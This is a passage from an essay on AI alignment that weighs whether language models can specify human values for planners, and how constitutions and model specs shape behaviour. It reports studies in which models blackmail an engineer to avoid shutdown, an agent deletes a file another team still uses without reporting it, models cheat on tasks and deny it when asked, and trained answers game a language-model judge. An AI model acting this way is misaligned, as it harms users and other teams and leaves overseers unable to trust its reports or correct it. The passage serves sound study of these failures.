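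A similar exchange had taken place under Wentworth's post on the pointers problem. Richard Ngo suggested that an advanced AI would know what people mean by English words, so designers could find the matching variables in its world model by describing a concept in English. Wentworth answered that the AI also has to do what people mean. Suppose developers train an AI to get someone to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what design the person wants and still supply one with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

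Ngo accepted this but thought it was a separate "motivation problem". He imagined an alien that learns in conversation exactly what people mean by happiness but doesn't care about it. Wentworth preferred to define the pointers problem more broadly, to include specifying what people mean well enough that an AI following the specification would do what they mean. Another commenter doubted that the AI would even share people's concepts. Its idea of a fusion generator might contain only the most efficient way to produce fusion, without the safety precautions a person would include.

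Language models have made that last worry less pressing, at least for everyday words, because they learn the words from people. They have done less to settle the question of motivation. Defenders of MIRI's view argue that contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. If a model has a false belief about infections, it will make wrong predictions, and training will correct the belief. But a model can predict infections equally well whether or not it values John Smith's health.

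Critics reply that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise bad predictions. They can, but an AI with some other goal may behave well because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal, and training would then have nothing to correct. Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that a better world model makes every goal easier to refer to, including the wrong ones. Both "help people" and "get people's approval" become easier to specify, and better understanding needn't change which of them training is more likely to produce.

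### A language model as the planner's utility function

This dispute mainly concerns agents that get their goals from training. Much of it doesn't apply to an agent with an explicit utility function. If the planner uses the language model to score every predicted outcome and picks the plan with the highest score, nobody has to train the agent to care about the scores. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett was proposing such a design: a general-purpose maximiser with a prompted GPT as its utility function.

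Barnett's answer was closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, with a language model supplying the reward. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, but only if people also solved several other problems. One was that a goal specified by human-level judgement might have strange flaws that appear only when an AI optimises it to the extreme.

Kokotajlo then asked whether the trained agent would want outcomes that are good for people or outcomes that the scorer, working normally, would rate highly. Suppose the agent reads a paper containing a harmful passage that happens to get the scorer's top rating. An agent with the second goal would reproduce the passage, even after its training had ended. A planner that called the scorer directly would also reproduce the passage if it came across it in its search.

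Bensinger's side asked what a language model adds, since people can already make moral judgements. One reply compared Barnett's program to another very short one, which dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. But a planner may have to score thousands of imagined futures before it acts, and no panel of people could do that fast enough. A defender of Barnett's view added that a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the agent and share its world model.

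Without a shared world model, a translator has to describe each predicted future in words. The V-JEPA 2 robot predicts the next camera image as about 360,000 unlabelled numbers, which a language model can't read directly. To score a future for John Smith, the translator would have to turn numbers like these into a sentence such as "John is at home and has no infection". It would need to find the infection in the world model, which is the binding problem again. If it instead wrote "John looks well and the nurses are pleased", a language model that understood every word could still give a high score to a future in which he is dying.

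A language model could avoid translation by predicting the consequences of each plan in words. The utility function would then score only the consequences the prediction mentions, and most of the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested on open-ended situations left a lot out.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised a related concern in the discussion of Barnett's post. An AI whose values differ slightly from people's might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference. The robot may also have to recognise people in a world that technology has greatly changed, which is harder than using the word "people" correctly in a conversation.

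The scores also have to be more precise than everyday moral judgement, because a planner's choice can depend on the gaps between utilities as well as their order, as it did for the walker with the umbrella. If rewording the question changed the gaps but not the order, the planner might choose a different plan, and a reviewer who checked only the order would miss the change.

Soares thinks that answering moral questions is the wrong test. In his example, Alice is in labour and has to get to hospital, but the car has a flat tyre. A model can give the right answer about what to do without identifying anything that a very powerful AI could safely maximise. He doesn't think ordinary people can identify such a thing either, except indirectly and with great care, so a scorer that matches an ordinary person would not be good enough.

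One commenter thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, and MIRI meant what they would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. Barnett's sense may be adequate for an AI with a limited task, and he said he thought GPT-4 represented substantial progress for that kind of AI. But a scorer based on that sense would be a poor choice for an AI that could reshape the world.

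Even a limited task can expose a scorer's errors. The language-model judge in the experiments by Yang and colleagues could presumably understand its plain-English criteria, but training still produced answers that the judge overrated. A planner that searches through many possible futures would test its scorer in much the same way at every decision.

### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies already write down in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude explains how Claude should act and why. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Both documents are public, so anyone can object to a principle, as the drug industry's trade body objected to NICE's weights.

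OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company also removed much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

These documents have no numerical weights. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to stop taking a medicine against their doctor's advice. Respect for the patient's agency favours a full answer, but harm minimisation may favour a more guarded one. A critic can work out which weights would reverse the choice in a QALY calculation, but can't calculate from the Model Spec how dangerous the medicine would have to be before the answer should change. They could ask the model about many medicines, but that would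 test how the model interprets the document, and two models might interpret it differently.

Written instructions have an advantage in cases nobody foresaw. The pizza drone's utility function has no term for cyclists, but a document that explains why harm matters gives a reader grounds to object to a flight that would knock a cyclist down, even if the document never mentions drones.

But developers use a constitution mainly to produce and select training material, and the trained network then acts on whatever it has learned. It doesn't compute its choices from the document, as a planner does from an explicit utility function. If Anthropic changed a sentence in its constitution, a model it had already trained would not change. Developers can also put written principles in a model's instructions, but how closely the model follows them still depends on its training.

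### From written principles to behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well Anthropic can close this gap. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. A language-model judge had checked that the AI behaved well in every example, but the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting examples with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's ordinary training gave a worse result. They then produced new examples in which the AI was more likely to explain its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

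A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, did equally well. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of tests than models trained on examples in which the AI itself faced the dilemma. This is good evidence that written principles can influence behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

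Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large and carefully made collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence of its motives, but this result is what one would expect if a model had learned the principles without fully adopting them.

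Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, using a limited set of fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating, and they say developers still need a way to make all the rewards consistent with the constitution. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that an Anthropic study published in August found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

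The security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often current models cheat on ordinary tasks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. It followed the literal instruction but ignored a condition any colleague would have assumed, that files still in use should be kept.

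OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, which supports Barnett's claim that language models can follow people's intentions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. All of these models understand plain English, so differences in understanding are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large. Differences in training are a more likely cause. If so, a developer can't assume that a model will do what an instruction means just because it can explain the meaning.

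Barnett's proposal also relies on models answering honestly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Qiezi (2026), in the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts. The institute doesn't consider these results proof of a humanlike intention to deceive, and it thinks the amount of cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, as well as on the model's abilities.

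These models were answering questions about their own conduct. A separate language model that only scores outcomes would have less reason to lie, but an agent's account of its actions could still mislead it. Reading the models' written reasoning did not expose all the cheating either, so a scorer would need records that the agent did not write, such as a log of the files it deleted.
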